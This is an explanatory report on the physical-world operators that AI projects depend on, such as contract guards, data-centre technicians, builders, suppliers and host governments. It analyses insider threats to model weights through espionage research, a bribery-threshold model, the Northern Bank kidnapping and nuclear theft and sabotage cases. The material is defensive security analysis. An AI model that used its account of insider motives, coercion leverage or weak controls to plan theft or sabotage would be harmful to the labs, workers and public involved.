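# How AI Projects Depend on Guards, Contractors, Data-Centre Staff and Military Partners Whose Values Differ from Leadership's

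## Whom does an AI project depend on in the physical world?

An AI project is a company or state programme that trains large AI models and puts them to use. A small leadership directs it, consisting of executives and a board in a company or officials in a state programme. The models run on specialised chips in very large buildings, and other people build, power and guard those buildings and repair what breaks. An *operator* is any person or body whose physical work or force a project relies on, such as a night guard or an army.

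Operators often want something different from what leadership wants. This difference is called *value divergence*, whether or not anyone acts on it. Security specialists worry that it may lead to theft, *sabotage* (deliberately damaging equipment, software or work, or deliberately failing to do a duty) or *coercion* (making someone act by threatening them, their family or their organisation). It can also protect the public when an operator refuses a harmful order.

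OpenAI depends on at least three other companies at the campus in Abilene, Texas, where it runs its models. A developer called Crusoe began building the campus in 2024, and Oracle soon agreed to lease part of it, DatacenterDynamics reported. Oracle's role is to fill the leased building with servers, according to EnergyNow (2025), while OpenAI is the main customer of Stargate, the joint venture behind the project. TIME (2026) names DPR Construction as a lead contractor on the site. Oracle also advertises the jobs of the technicians who maintain the machines and the manager in charge of physical security.

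Guards can be another contract removed from the AI company. Microsoft owns data centres that OpenAI uses, and it buys much of its guarding from Securitas, a Swedish security company. Securitas protects more than 400 Microsoft sites, according to its *Raising the bar for Microsoft datacenter security*, which the two companies wrote together.

### Who owns and staffs the sites

Abilene is typical of the largest sites, where an AI lab often uses a data centre that another company owns. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it third in the world among those the research group tracks, at about 824 megawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Amazon owns the top-ranked site, New Carlisle, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses it. Epoch AI's running record of the sites with the most computing power also lists Colossus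 1, which SpaceX's AI arm owns and Anthropic uses, and Fairwater Atlanta, which Microsoft owns and shares with OpenAI. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site, but it was a giant data-centre owner before it was an AI lab.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) uses the filing to compare what the company buys with what it rents. Anthropic bought $482 million of buildings, machines and other equipment between January and June 2026. At the end of June, it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had yet to begin. Landlords, developers, chip lessors and cloud providers finance the buildings and hardware, while Anthropic mostly contributes a promise to pay.

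Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on the big cloud companies. It will still rely on outside partners, however. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that these partners will secure the land, power and facilities for the data centres, then manage them over the long term. One partner, Fluidstack, both develops and operates sites. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) names the owners of another group of new US data centres as Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, the fund that invests Singapore's reserves. A foreign state's investment fund will therefore be part-landlord to an American AI lab, which need not be sinister but adds another party with its own aims.

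Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, but they also compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from how it uses their machines. SpaceX is also both a supplier and a competitor. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reads SpaceX's prospectus to mean that either company can end their $1.25-billion-a-month deal on ninety days' notice. If that reading is right, SpaceX could take away a large block of Anthropic's computing without breaking any law or contract.

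Few people work in a data centre once it is finished. In a promotional fact sheet, Oracle (2025) counted more than 6,400 construction workers a day at Abilene and promised nearly 1,700 lasting jobs there and at a nearby expansion. Eight months earlier, Crusoe had expected only a little over 100 full-time jobs, in roles such as technician, turbine operator and maintenance worker, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). In Sweden, Microsoft (2025) employs about 230 people across data centres in three towns, and its list of jobs at the sites includes "security contractors". This matters for security because thousands of people from many firms enter a site during construction, while a few hundred have free access to it afterwards.

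Data-centre guards largely work for contractors, and their pay is not especially high. Securitas protects Microsoft data centres in 31 countries under an agreement it extended for five years (Securitas, 2023). Its American competitor, Allied Universal, offered $19.50 an hour for an unarmed post at an Atlanta data centre, with duties that included controlling access and monitoring cameras and alarms (*Data Center Security Professional*). It offered $27.27 an hour for an overnight post in Sterling, Virginia, for which it wanted data-centre experience (*Security Officer*, 2026). At full-time hours, these rates come to roughly $41,000 and $57,000 a year, though two adverts give only a rough sense of the range.

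In September 2026, about 14,000 security officers voted to authorise a strike over alleged breaches of labour law, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce, but they work for firms such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld. Jones (2026), in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*, lists their complaints as low wages, poor training, understaffing and no health care for their families. The strike went ahead later that month, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike*. Guards in Washington State seem to face similar conditions. Hernandez, Lopezlira and Rhee (2026), in *Demographic and Job Characteristics of the Security Guard Workforce*, found that guards there face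 more assaults and fatal injuries than many other workers, often without the benefits or training that comparable jobs provide.

### What each group can reach

The table lists the main groups of operators. *Colocation*, in the sixth row, means renting space for one's computers in a data centre that another company owns and staffs.

| Operators | Who employs them | What they can reach | How their aims may differ from leadership's |
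|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Mostly contract security firms | Doors, cameras, alarms, visitor records | Better pay, staffing and health cover; their employer has many other clients |
| Data-centre technicians | The firm that runs the site, such as Oracle at Abilene | Servers, storage, cables, control equipment | Their careers lie with the site's operator and not with the lab |
| Builders | Construction firms and their subcontractors | Walls, wiring, power and cooling, before most protections are in place | Want the building work but may fear what AI does to other jobs; want safety where managers want speed |
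| Cleaners and maintenance staff | Facility-services firms, sometimes the guards' own employer | Rooms and corridors, often when few others are there | Wages and hours; little stake in the project |
| Hardware suppliers | Chip designers, manufacturers and parts makers | Chips, built-in software, power and cooling gear, before delivery | Sell to the lab's competitors; may answer to another government |
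| Cloud and colocation firms | Independent companies | The whole site, its power and network, and the lab's pattern of use | May compete with the lab while investing in it |
| Armed forces and host governments | States | Land, permits, electricity, the law, physical force | National advantage, public order, control over the technology |

The evidence for the last column is uneven. Guards and the building trades have stated their grievances in public. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that unions welcome the construction work from data centres but dislike the prospect of AI replacing their members elsewhere. Safety is also a concern at Abilene, where TIME found three separate incidents in 2025 in which workers broke their legs. A project manager blamed a "rush" for one of them, in which a worker's leg was broken under 1,400 pounds of glass panels.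 The entries for cleaners and technicians are guesses based on what people in such jobs usually want.

The groups also overlap. Allied Universal's *Data Center Security & Facility Services* offers guards and facility services as one package. At a site that buys the package, the same company's staff check badges at the door and work in the rooms behind it. This is convenient, but one badly run employer could weaken both security and facility services.

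Only a few firms make the key hardware, so buyers have little power to insist on better security, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Some components come from China, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats those as especially risky because someone could tamper with them before installation. The paper also predicts that companies will put many data centres outside the West, where energy and permits are easier to get. A project that uses those sites also depends on their host governments.

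### Insiders, weights and secrets

An *insider* is anyone with authorised access to a site, a system or a secret, whoever pays them. A contractor's guard with a badge is therefore an insider. A hacker without authorised access is an outsider, but may recruit or trick an insider. An *insider threat* is an insider who may use their access to do harm, willingly or not.

The two things most worth stealing from an AI project are its *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and its *algorithmic secrets*, which are unpublished methods for building models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on the weights because training takes an enormous investment in chips, data and know-how, and a thief who has the finished weights can skip nearly all of it. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model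 and a knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights may reveal, and can then use the model with none of the lab's restrictions or monitoring.

A leading model's weights take up terabytes, far too much for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation. An engineer can remember an algorithmic secret, however, and many engineers need to know such secrets to do their jobs. Different operators are therefore close to each kind of secret. A technician beside the storage racks is close to the weights but may not know how the lab trained them, while a guard or cleaner at the lab's offices works away from the racks but among people who talk about methods all day. The guards who went on strike in California protect offices.

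### The five security levels

RAND also proposed the scale that labs and policymakers now use to discuss how well a project protects its weights. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. A lab at Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at Level 2 can probably stop professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest. At Level 3, it can probably also stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies. Security Level 5, or SL5, should plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

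Insiders first appear on the scale at Level 3, but they also matter at higher levels, since a state can recruit a guard as easily as a criminal gang can, and probably more easily. Of the 32 experts interviewed for the report, two specialised in insider threats and most of the others came from information security or the AI companies, so the report is likely to be a better guide to computers than to people. It also covers only theft, which excludes an operator who cut the power or damaged a cooling system.

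*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), sets out the current form of Level 5 in a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drew on security staff from AI labs, data-centre firms and government. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with new security features. The measures are meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

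Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the integrity and availability of a lab's models and research as well as their secrecy, so they address sabotage as well as theft. They would also extend the main contractor's security terms to its subcontractors, check suppliers as far down as "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers", and sort staff into tiers by access. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough, and leave open whether the state must help. If it must, a lab that wants protection from one government will need to rely more on another.

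No lab appears to be close to this standard. Current best practice at the leading labs falls short of Level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The older standards that data centres follow do little to close the gap because they were not designed for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation compared those standards with what AI training needs, but only for data centres with a single owner and a single tenant. It expects the problem to be far more complicated under other ownership models, such as those at Abilene, New Carlisle and Anthropic Direct.

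### Acting for someone else

Economists call the general difficulty the *principal–agent problem*. A principal relies on an agent to act for it, but the agent has its own aims, and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. A homeowner has this problem with a roofer, as does a lab with the guard on its night shift.

A guard's work is hard to evaluate. A badly built roof will leak when it rains, but on almost every night nothing happens at a data centre, whether the guard is alert or asleep, so the lab can't judge the guard by the outcome. It can check that someone walked the rounds, but not whether they were paying attention.

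When contracts form a chain, the problem of differing aims recurs at every link. OpenAI relies on Microsoft, Microsoft on Securitas, and Securitas on the guard at the gate. Securitas wants a satisfied client and a reasonable profit, which is close to what Microsoft wants from it but not identical, because training and extra staff cost money. By the time an instruction from OpenAI's leadership reaches a guard as written orders, two other companies have had a say in it. Global Data Center Hub (2026) notes in *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* that the power, the building, the machines and the cables can each have a different owner, so a single site may have several such chains.

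Leadership is a very small group. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust of independent trustees will generally choose a majority of the board. Employees get a class of shares that lets them vote on a few limited questions, but guards who work for a contractor are not employees and get no such vote.

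None of this makes the guard a danger. Wanting something different from leadership, having access, and using that access because of the difference are three separate things. An electrician who fears that AI will put a sister out of work and still wires a data centre carefully has different values and access, but has done nothing wrong. The 14,000 California guards also had grievances and access, but they acted on their differences openly and together, by striking after a vote.

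People who share the leadership's values can also cause harm. A technician who believes in everything the lab is doing may still copy a file if a stranger threatens their children, or let an intruder in by mistake. Insider theft and sabotage always require access. Screening contractors for their opinions of AI would exclude many honest electricians and would not exclude that technician.

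## Why would an operator act against the project?

Few people with access to valuable secrets ever betray them. Taylor and Snow, who studied why Americans commit treason, estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 people with classified access do so. Their figure leaves out spies who were never caught, and governments usually vet people with access to secrets more thoroughly than contractors vet guards. But even if operators at AI projects were a hundred times as likely to do something similar, more than 999 in 1,000 never would.

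Many security professionals sort the motives of the exceptions with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. According to *All About MICE*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, the CIA drew up the list from its own experience. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. Either way, the list came from people who recruited spies, and it covers what a recruiter can use to control someone. It omits grievance, which can lead a person to act without a recruiter, and carelessness, which requires no motive. Taylor and Snow instead list money, ideology, disgruntlement and ingratiation (the wish to please somebody), leaving out coercion.

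### From trusted worker to harmful act

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, is the standard example of an insider who betrayed his organization for money. He received more than $2 million.

Money has become a less common motive for espionage, although cases like this make it look like the main danger. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Money was a motive for 45% of those who began in the 1980s, but for only 28% of the 67 who began in 1990 or later. In that later group, 68% received no payment. Some may have hoped for money and never got it, since the authorities stopped a quarter of the group before they could pass anything on.

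Most of the later group (60%) volunteered. Family or friends recruited 40% of the others, and a foreign intelligence service recruited the rest. A lab that only warned its technicians about strangers offering money would therefore miss most of the problem. Herbig also found that contractors, people without security clearances and people whose jobs were unrelated to their spying each made up a growing share of offenders. Many of the operators at an AI project fit at least one of these descriptions.

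An operator can act against a project out of belief, without being paid to. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave thousands of its classified documents to journalists. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, he said that he had gradually become disillusioned with the agency's programmes and was frustrated that raising his ethical concerns had no effect. People still disagree about whether the leak did more good than harm. His disillusionment came from doing the job, so his employer could not have found it by testing his opinions on his first day.

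Loyalty to another group resembles belief but doesn't depend on what the project does. Someone with no objection to a data centre may still put their country, faith or family ahead of it when the two conflict. Herbig found that divided loyalties were the second most common motive among recent American spies, at 22%. An extreme case is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), he had told colleagues for years that he put religious law above the US Constitution, and he had exchanged emails with a foreign terrorist. Divided loyalty has also led a few bodyguards to kill the leaders they protected.

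An operator may also act out of personal grievance. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski et al., 2005) describes a system administrator at an American defence manufacturer who had built the company's computer network and run it alone. As the company grew, it gave him a smaller role, which angered him. He got hold of the only backups of the software that ran the factory, and after the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, a program he had left behind deleted the original. The company put the damage at over $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

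Intelligence staff seem to take grievance more seriously than greed. *Psychology of Espionage*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes a survey in which employees ranked ambition, anger leading to a need for revenge, loneliness and feeling unrewarded as the top vulnerabilities. Drug abuse and illicit sex came second, and crises over debt, work or mental health came third. The survey shows what employees believe about spies, which may not match what spies are like.

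Ego is usually mixed with other motives. Robert Hanssen was a senior FBI analyst who spied for Moscow while his job gave him a close view of the bureau's hunt for spies. According to a 2003 US Justice Department report quoted by Bunn and Sagan, he started spying partly because he had low self-esteem and wanted to prove that he was cleverer than other people. Espionage had fascinated him all his life, and he wanted to be a "player" in it. He also wanted the money, felt few moral restraints and thought he could get away with it. It is hard to say which of these was the cause, and removing any one of them might not have stopped him. ASIS International likewise finds that most insiders recruited by outsiders have more than one motive.

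Careless people do harm without wanting to. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where everyone going to the vault had to pass through two radiation detectors. A building next door made medical isotopes, and every Thursday it released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive detector. The staff turned that detector off on Thursdays, so every insider knew which day to choose for a theft. A technician who props open a data-centre door while carrying in servers makes the same kind of mistake.

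### A simple model of the choice

Economists often treat crime as a choice in which a person compares what they would gain with what they could expect to lose. The same approach gives a rough model of an operator who is thinking about stealing or damaging something. The operator acts if

B + V > q(W + F)

The left side is what the operator gains. *B* is the payment offered, and *V* is how much the operator values the act itself, for example for the satisfaction of taking revenge or slowing down a technology they fear. Nearly everyone finds the act repugnant, which makes *V* negative for them.

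The right side is what the operator expects to lose. *q* is the chance of getting caught, *W* is how much more their job is worth to them than the next-best job they could get, and *F* covers all other penalties, such as prison, fines and shame.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a guard earns $57,000 a year, could earn $52,000 elsewhere, and expects to stay for five years, so *W* is $25,000. Suppose also that *F* is $200,000 and the guard has an even chance of getting caught, so *q* is 0.5. The expected loss is then half of $225,000, or $112,500. A guard who is indifferent to the act itself would need a bribe larger than that. The table shows how the threshold changes when one number changes and the others stay the same.

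| What changes | Bribe must exceed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (V = 0, q = 0.5, W = $25,000, F = $200,000) | $112,500 |
| The guard somewhat wants to do it (V = $50,000) | $62,500 |
| The guard badly wants to do it (V = $150,000) | No bribe needed |
| The guard finds it repugnant (V = −$100,000) | $212,500 |
| The job is worth twice as much (W = $50,000) | $125,000 |
| The guard is likelier to get caught (q = 0.8) | $180,000 |

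The third row matters most for value divergence. Once *V* passes $112,500, the guard will act without being paid, so a project that looks for suspicious payments will find none. This would fit the many unpaid volunteers in Herbig's data.

Higher pay does little here. Another $5,000 a year for five years costs the employer $25,000 but raises the threshold by just $12,500, because the guard loses the job only if caught. Raising the chance of getting caught to 80% raises it by $67,500. These results depend on *F* being much larger than *W*, which seems reasonable for a crime that carries a prison sentence. Pay may help more through *V*, because a guard who feels fairly treated has less reason to want revenge.

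The model also assumes that the guard keeps the bribe even if caught. If the police would confiscate it, the guard keeps only half of it on average, and the threshold doubles to $225,000.

A government could easily afford any of these sums. The draft SL5 standard describes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion, who could pay the most reluctant guard in the table several thousand times over. But such an attacker has no safe way to find out who would accept. Anyone who receives an offer may report it to the police, so staff who report strange approaches protect the project in a way that the inequality doesn't capture.

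The model also misses that the decision depends on the operator's own belief about *q*, which can be badly wrong. Hanssen was convinced that he would get away with it, and he had some grounds for this, as he could search the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. But a US court convicted him in 2001. Some people act in a rage without weighing anything up. Others would refuse whatever they were offered, and describing them as having a very large negative *V* is a little artificial. The model doesn't cover careless people at all, because they never decide to do harm.

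The inequality's biggest omission is that it treats *V* as fixed, when people's feelings about their work change over time. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, note that most known insiders who did harm turned against their organisation after joining it, rather than infiltrating it deliberately. *Personnel Security*, from Britain's protective security agency, NPSA, also describes employees who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties later changed. A check at the hiring stage measures *V* when the person's relationship with the organisation is probably at its best.

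### How a grievance becomes sabotage

The best-known attempt to follow this change over time comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers worked with the US Secret Service to collect about 150 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders misused computer systems in American critical infrastructure, such as banking, energy and defence manufacturing. In 49 of these, the insider mainly aimed to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, looked for common patterns in how the sabotage came about.

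In one account, a worker who turns against an employer often starts out in a pleasant job. The worker gets used to certain freedoms or to being the only person who understands a system, and lax managers let these expectations grow. Then something takes the freedom or recognition away, such as a new supervisor who enforces the rules, a missed promotion or a disappointing bonus. The worker becomes resentful and starts to arrive late, quarrel with colleagues or do poor work.

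Managers usually respond with a reprimand or a demotion. This may correct the behaviour, but in some people it deepens the resentment and leads to worse behaviour, which brings further punishment. Eventually the worker begins to prepare an attack, often by creating a secret way into the system. Many attack only after losing their jobs. Of the 49 saboteurs, 59% were former employees.

The employer can get into a cycle of its own, which Moore and colleagues call the Trust Trap. Managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse and so discover fewer problems, which makes the risk seem low and their trust seem justified. The worker's resentment can therefore grow for a long time while the employer notices less and less.

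The figures fit this account. In 92% of the 49 cases, the attack followed a negative event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute, demotion or transfer. Revenge was a motive for 84% of the saboteurs, but only 57% had seemed disgruntled to others. A closer analysis of 30 of the cases found that 29 of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or colleague by their behaviour.

These percentages are less useful for prediction than they look. The cases came from news reports, court records and Secret Service files, but companies often don't report insider attacks because they lack evidence or fear bad publicity. Keeney and colleagues warn that the cases they found may not represent the unreported ones. They also left out insiders whose main motive was money, so we can't conclude from the 84% figure for revenge that it is a more common motive than greed.

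The 97% figure may also be too high. Moore's team chose the 30 cases because their files held enough information, and a file is likely to be fuller when colleagues had noticed something and could tell an investigator about it. Hindsight may have raised the figure too, since a colleague's odd behaviour looks more ominous after the servers have gone down. The researchers also had no comparison group of workers who were demoted or argued with colleagues and then did no damage. Many harmless people match the description, so using it to screen staff would produce a great many false alarms. Moore and colleagues themselves say that nobody can confidently generalise from case comparisons like theirs.

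The sequence of events is still plausible, and the researchers saw it in most cases, but it applies better to some operators than to others. Of the 49 saboteurs, 86% held technical jobs, and employers had given 90% of them administrator or other privileged access when hiring them. They resemble data-centre technicians and the lab's own system administrators but have little in common with guards, cleaners or electricians, so the study offers little evidence about what an aggrieved guard would do.

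The California guards who voted to strike in September had grievances, but unlike these saboteurs they have a union and a public way to complain. Bunn and Sagan think complaint procedures that lead to visible results can do a lot to reduce disgruntlement without being difficult or expensive. They add that disgruntled staff are less likely to report odd behaviour by others. A resentful guard who would never steal anything could still make theft easier. But Bunn and Sagan caution that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the chance that an insider will steal nuclear material or sabotage a reactor, and the same presumably applies to stealing model weights.

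### When somebody threatens the operator's family

Coercion can turn an operator against a project without any value divergence at all. In the model, the harm threatened takes the place of the bribe. If *H* is the worth to the operator of preventing that harm, the operator acts when

H + V > q(W + F)

An operator might be so devoted to the project that *V* is minus $1 million. With the same invented numbers, a briber would have to offer more than $1,112,500. A kidnapper holding the operator's children would not have to offer any money, because most parents would give up far more than that to get them back. Loyalty enters the inequality only through *V*, and no ordinary amount of it will outweigh *H*. Loyalty may even make someone a target, because employers tend to give access to the people they trust most.

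In December 2004, three masked men came to the home of Chris Ward, who worked at the Northern Bank's headquarters in Belfast, and took him away while his family stayed behind as hostages. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, they drove him to the County Down house of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, where two men posing as police officers had already arrived. Ward and McMullan then went to work as usual while the gang held their families. The two men were key-holders for the vault, and the gang got away with £26.5 million, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*.

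Bunn and Sagan explain that the bank guarded against a dishonest employee by requiring two managers to open its vault together. This is a form of the *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act or be present in a sensitive place. The rule works well against bribery because a thief must find two corruptible people who also trust each other. It was much weaker against kidnapping because the gang only had to target two households. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no background check or monitoring programme can prevent insiders from acting to protect their families.

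Police blamed the Provisional IRA for the robbery, but Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, denied that the group was involved. Months later, prosecutors charged Ward with taking part. They accused him of changing a work rota so that he and McMullan would both be on duty that day, according to IrishCentral. Ward denied everything. The case was circumstantial and collapsed in 2008 after the claim about the rota failed. The prosecution offered no further evidence, and the judge found Ward not guilty on all three counts, The Independent reported.

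Ward's trial shows that, long after the hostages are free, investigators may find it hard to tell a coerced insider from a willing one. Both go to work, open the vault and tell nobody. An operator who knows this has reason to fear that *F* will apply even if they acted under threat, and may hesitate to come forward afterwards.

It is hard to say how common coercion is. Bunn and Sagan cite a 1980 review of major crimes which concluded that coercion often succeeds when criminals try it, and they report that Chechen terrorists commonly kidnapped people to force the victims' relatives to cooperate. But coercion is not among the leading motives that Herbig found for American spies. Perhaps it is rarer in espionage than in robbery because a spy must keep cooperating for months or years and has many chances to ask for help, while a robber needs an insider's cooperation for only one day. Copying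 model weights or disabling a cooling system could also take a single shift, so robbery may be the closer comparison.

A government could apply the same pressure without kidnapping anyone. If an operator's parents live under its rule, it can threaten their jobs, their passports or their freedom, and the operator may be thousands of miles away when the call comes. Having relatives in such a country is no sign of disloyalty. It just gives that government something to threaten, in the way that having a family in Belfast gave the gang something to threaten. (Governments can also put pressure on whole companies, which need not involve any individual's family.)

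### How far do values diverge?

Public opinion gives a first idea of how many operators might disagree with an AI company's leadership. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that in September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. The poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of about three percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same figure, 63%, in February, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one survey.

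But both polls surveyed adults in general, so the 64% figure is not an estimate of the share of guards who disagree with the lab they protect. The people who guard and repair data centres are not a random sample of adults. Someone who strongly objects to AI may refuse to work at such a site, which would make the staff more favourable than the public. Others may take the job because it is the best one nearby, whatever they think of the product. Construction workers could lean either way, as the mixed views of their unions suggest.

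The disagreement in the polls is also mild. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want it to succeed and may see no value in sabotage. On some questions, the public and AI executives may hold similar views. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and most leaders of AI companies would say they want human control too. The disagreement would then be about speed and whether to trust the companies.

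A rough calculation shows that workers who disagree with a project's leadership are likely to far outnumber those who act against it. Oracle has promised nearly 1,700 lasting jobs at Abilene and its nearby expansion. If those workers thought like the general public, about 1,090 of them would believe AI is developing too fast. If they also betrayed their employer at the highest rate that Taylor and Snow's figure allows for people with classified access, the expected number of traitors would be 0.017, or about one for every 59 workforces of that size. Either assumption could be wrong, and data-centre workers could easily be ten times as likely to do harm as vetted officials. Even then, thousands of workers would disagree with the leadership for every one who acted on it.

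## What do insider cases at nuclear sites show?

Nuclear plants and laboratories have had to protect dangerous material from their own staff for decades, so they are an obvious source of evidence about insiders. The best-known finding comes from Bunn and Sagan's 2014 guide, which collects security failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. Insiders committed or helped commit every theft of nuclear material that has been explained.

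In the remaining thefts, which nobody has explained, someone secretly took material in bulk form (such as powder, which a site has to weigh because it can't count it), and the site didn't know any was missing. Bunn and Sagan are confident that insiders took this material too. They are probably right, since a burglar would usually cut a fence or set off an alarm, but this is an inference. A site that can't tell when its uranium is gone may also miss an intruder. In 2012, three protesters, one of them 82 years old, got through four layers of fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the wall of a uranium store before guards responded.

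Later work has reached similar conclusions. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, found insiders in every publicly reported theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two materials that can fuel a bomb. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, repeated the finding and added that most known sabotage involved insiders. A fact sheet from the US government's nuclear security agency, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), puts the share of thefts involving insiders at a slightly more cautious "almost all". However, these sources draw on many of the same cases, so their agreement adds little evidence.

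The finding is also easy to misread, because it gives the share of thieves who were insiders, while a manager wants to know how likely an insider is to steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people work at nuclear sites and ten of them steal something over twenty years, while fences and guards keep every outsider out. Insiders would have committed 100% of the thefts, yet 99.99% of insiders would have stolen nothing. The 100% figure may be partly good news, because it means that no outsider managed to steal anything.

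### Stealing uranium

Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at Luch, a state nuclear research institute near Moscow, where he weighed and recorded highly enriched uranium and handed it out to research teams. The uranium was enriched to 90% uranium-235, which made it suitable for weapons. He had worked there since the mid-1970s, but inflation after the collapse of the Soviet Union had eroded the value of his pay. He wanted a new stove and refrigerator and, according to Hobbs and Moran, decided to take uranium after reading in a local newspaper that someone had taken 1,200 grams from another site.

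In 1992, Smirnov stole about 1.5 kg of uranium in 25 to 30 small thefts over three and a half months. He waited until he was alone, which was easy because the laboratory apparently had no two-person rule. Luch kept accounts of its uranium, but processing always loses a little, so the institute tolerated losses of around 3%. Smirnov took about 1%, so the accounts showed nothing unusual.

The police caught Smirnov by luck. He was taking the uranium to a railway station when he met three neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from a factory. Officers arrested all four, and Smirnov told them what was in his bag because he feared they would open it and contaminate the room. He had no buyer and had assumed that foreign firms in Moscow would be interested. A court gave him three years' probation. Luch had never noticed the loss, so without the battery case the theft might still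 be unknown, and there may well be other undetected thefts like it.

Smirnov worked alone, but in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. At Smirnov's pace, one person would have needed about three and a half years to take that much. Russia's security service, the FSB, revealed the plot and claimed credit for stopping it. Little is public about the conspirators' jobs, motives or access, or about how the FSB found them. Bunn and Sagan know the type of material only from Bunn's 2000 interview with a Russian official. The attempt probably happened in some form, because the official in charge of the atomic energy ministry's material accounts also discussed it, but the FSB had reasons to exaggerate a plot it had foiled.

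Many nuclear security systems assume that an insider works alone. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most nuclear security experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. Yet groups committed about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider crime. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, describe a case at Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian facility, where investigators accused a production director, the deputy head of finance and seven others of diverting 5–10% of an isotope solution for profit. Colleagues knew but excused it because "there was no other way ... to make money". Investigators became suspicious when they saw houses and cars that nobody could afford on the facility's salaries.

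A two-person rule would have made Smirnov's thefts much harder, but it would have done little at Elektrokhimpribor, where the second person might also have been in the group.

### Sabotage at reactors

Koeberg, a power plant near Cape Town, provides the clearest nuclear case of a worker whose values led to sabotage. Rodney Wilkinson, a South African opponent of apartheid, worked there as a labourer during its construction. He stole a set of site plans, took them to Zimbabwe and gave them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement. The ANC checked who he was and then persuaded him to go back and attack the plant himself. Koeberg rehired him as a safety officer, apparently without vetting him.

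In December 1982, Wilkinson placed four mines inside the plant, which exploded on a Saturday when few people were there. He and the ANC had planned the attack for before the reactors were fuelled, to avoid releasing radiation. According to Hobbs and Moran, the explosions did about $50 million of damage and delayed the plant by eighteen months. Managers had expected the ANC to attack and had identified 16 December as a likely date, two days before the explosions. They failed to identify Wilkinson as a threat, although a guard had once caught him bringing forbidden items on to the site and let him off with a warning. The ANC claimed responsibility at once. Wilkinson fled the country, never stood trial and received an amnesty in 1999. Many people today would side with him against the government he was fighting.

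On 5 August 2014, somebody at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor, opened a valve by hand and drained the main steam turbine's lubricating oil, causing the turbine to seize up. Whoever did it also took a step to hide what had happened, so an accident is very unlikely, but the motive is still unknown. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and Belgium's regulator found no effect on the safety of workers or the public, according to World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*.

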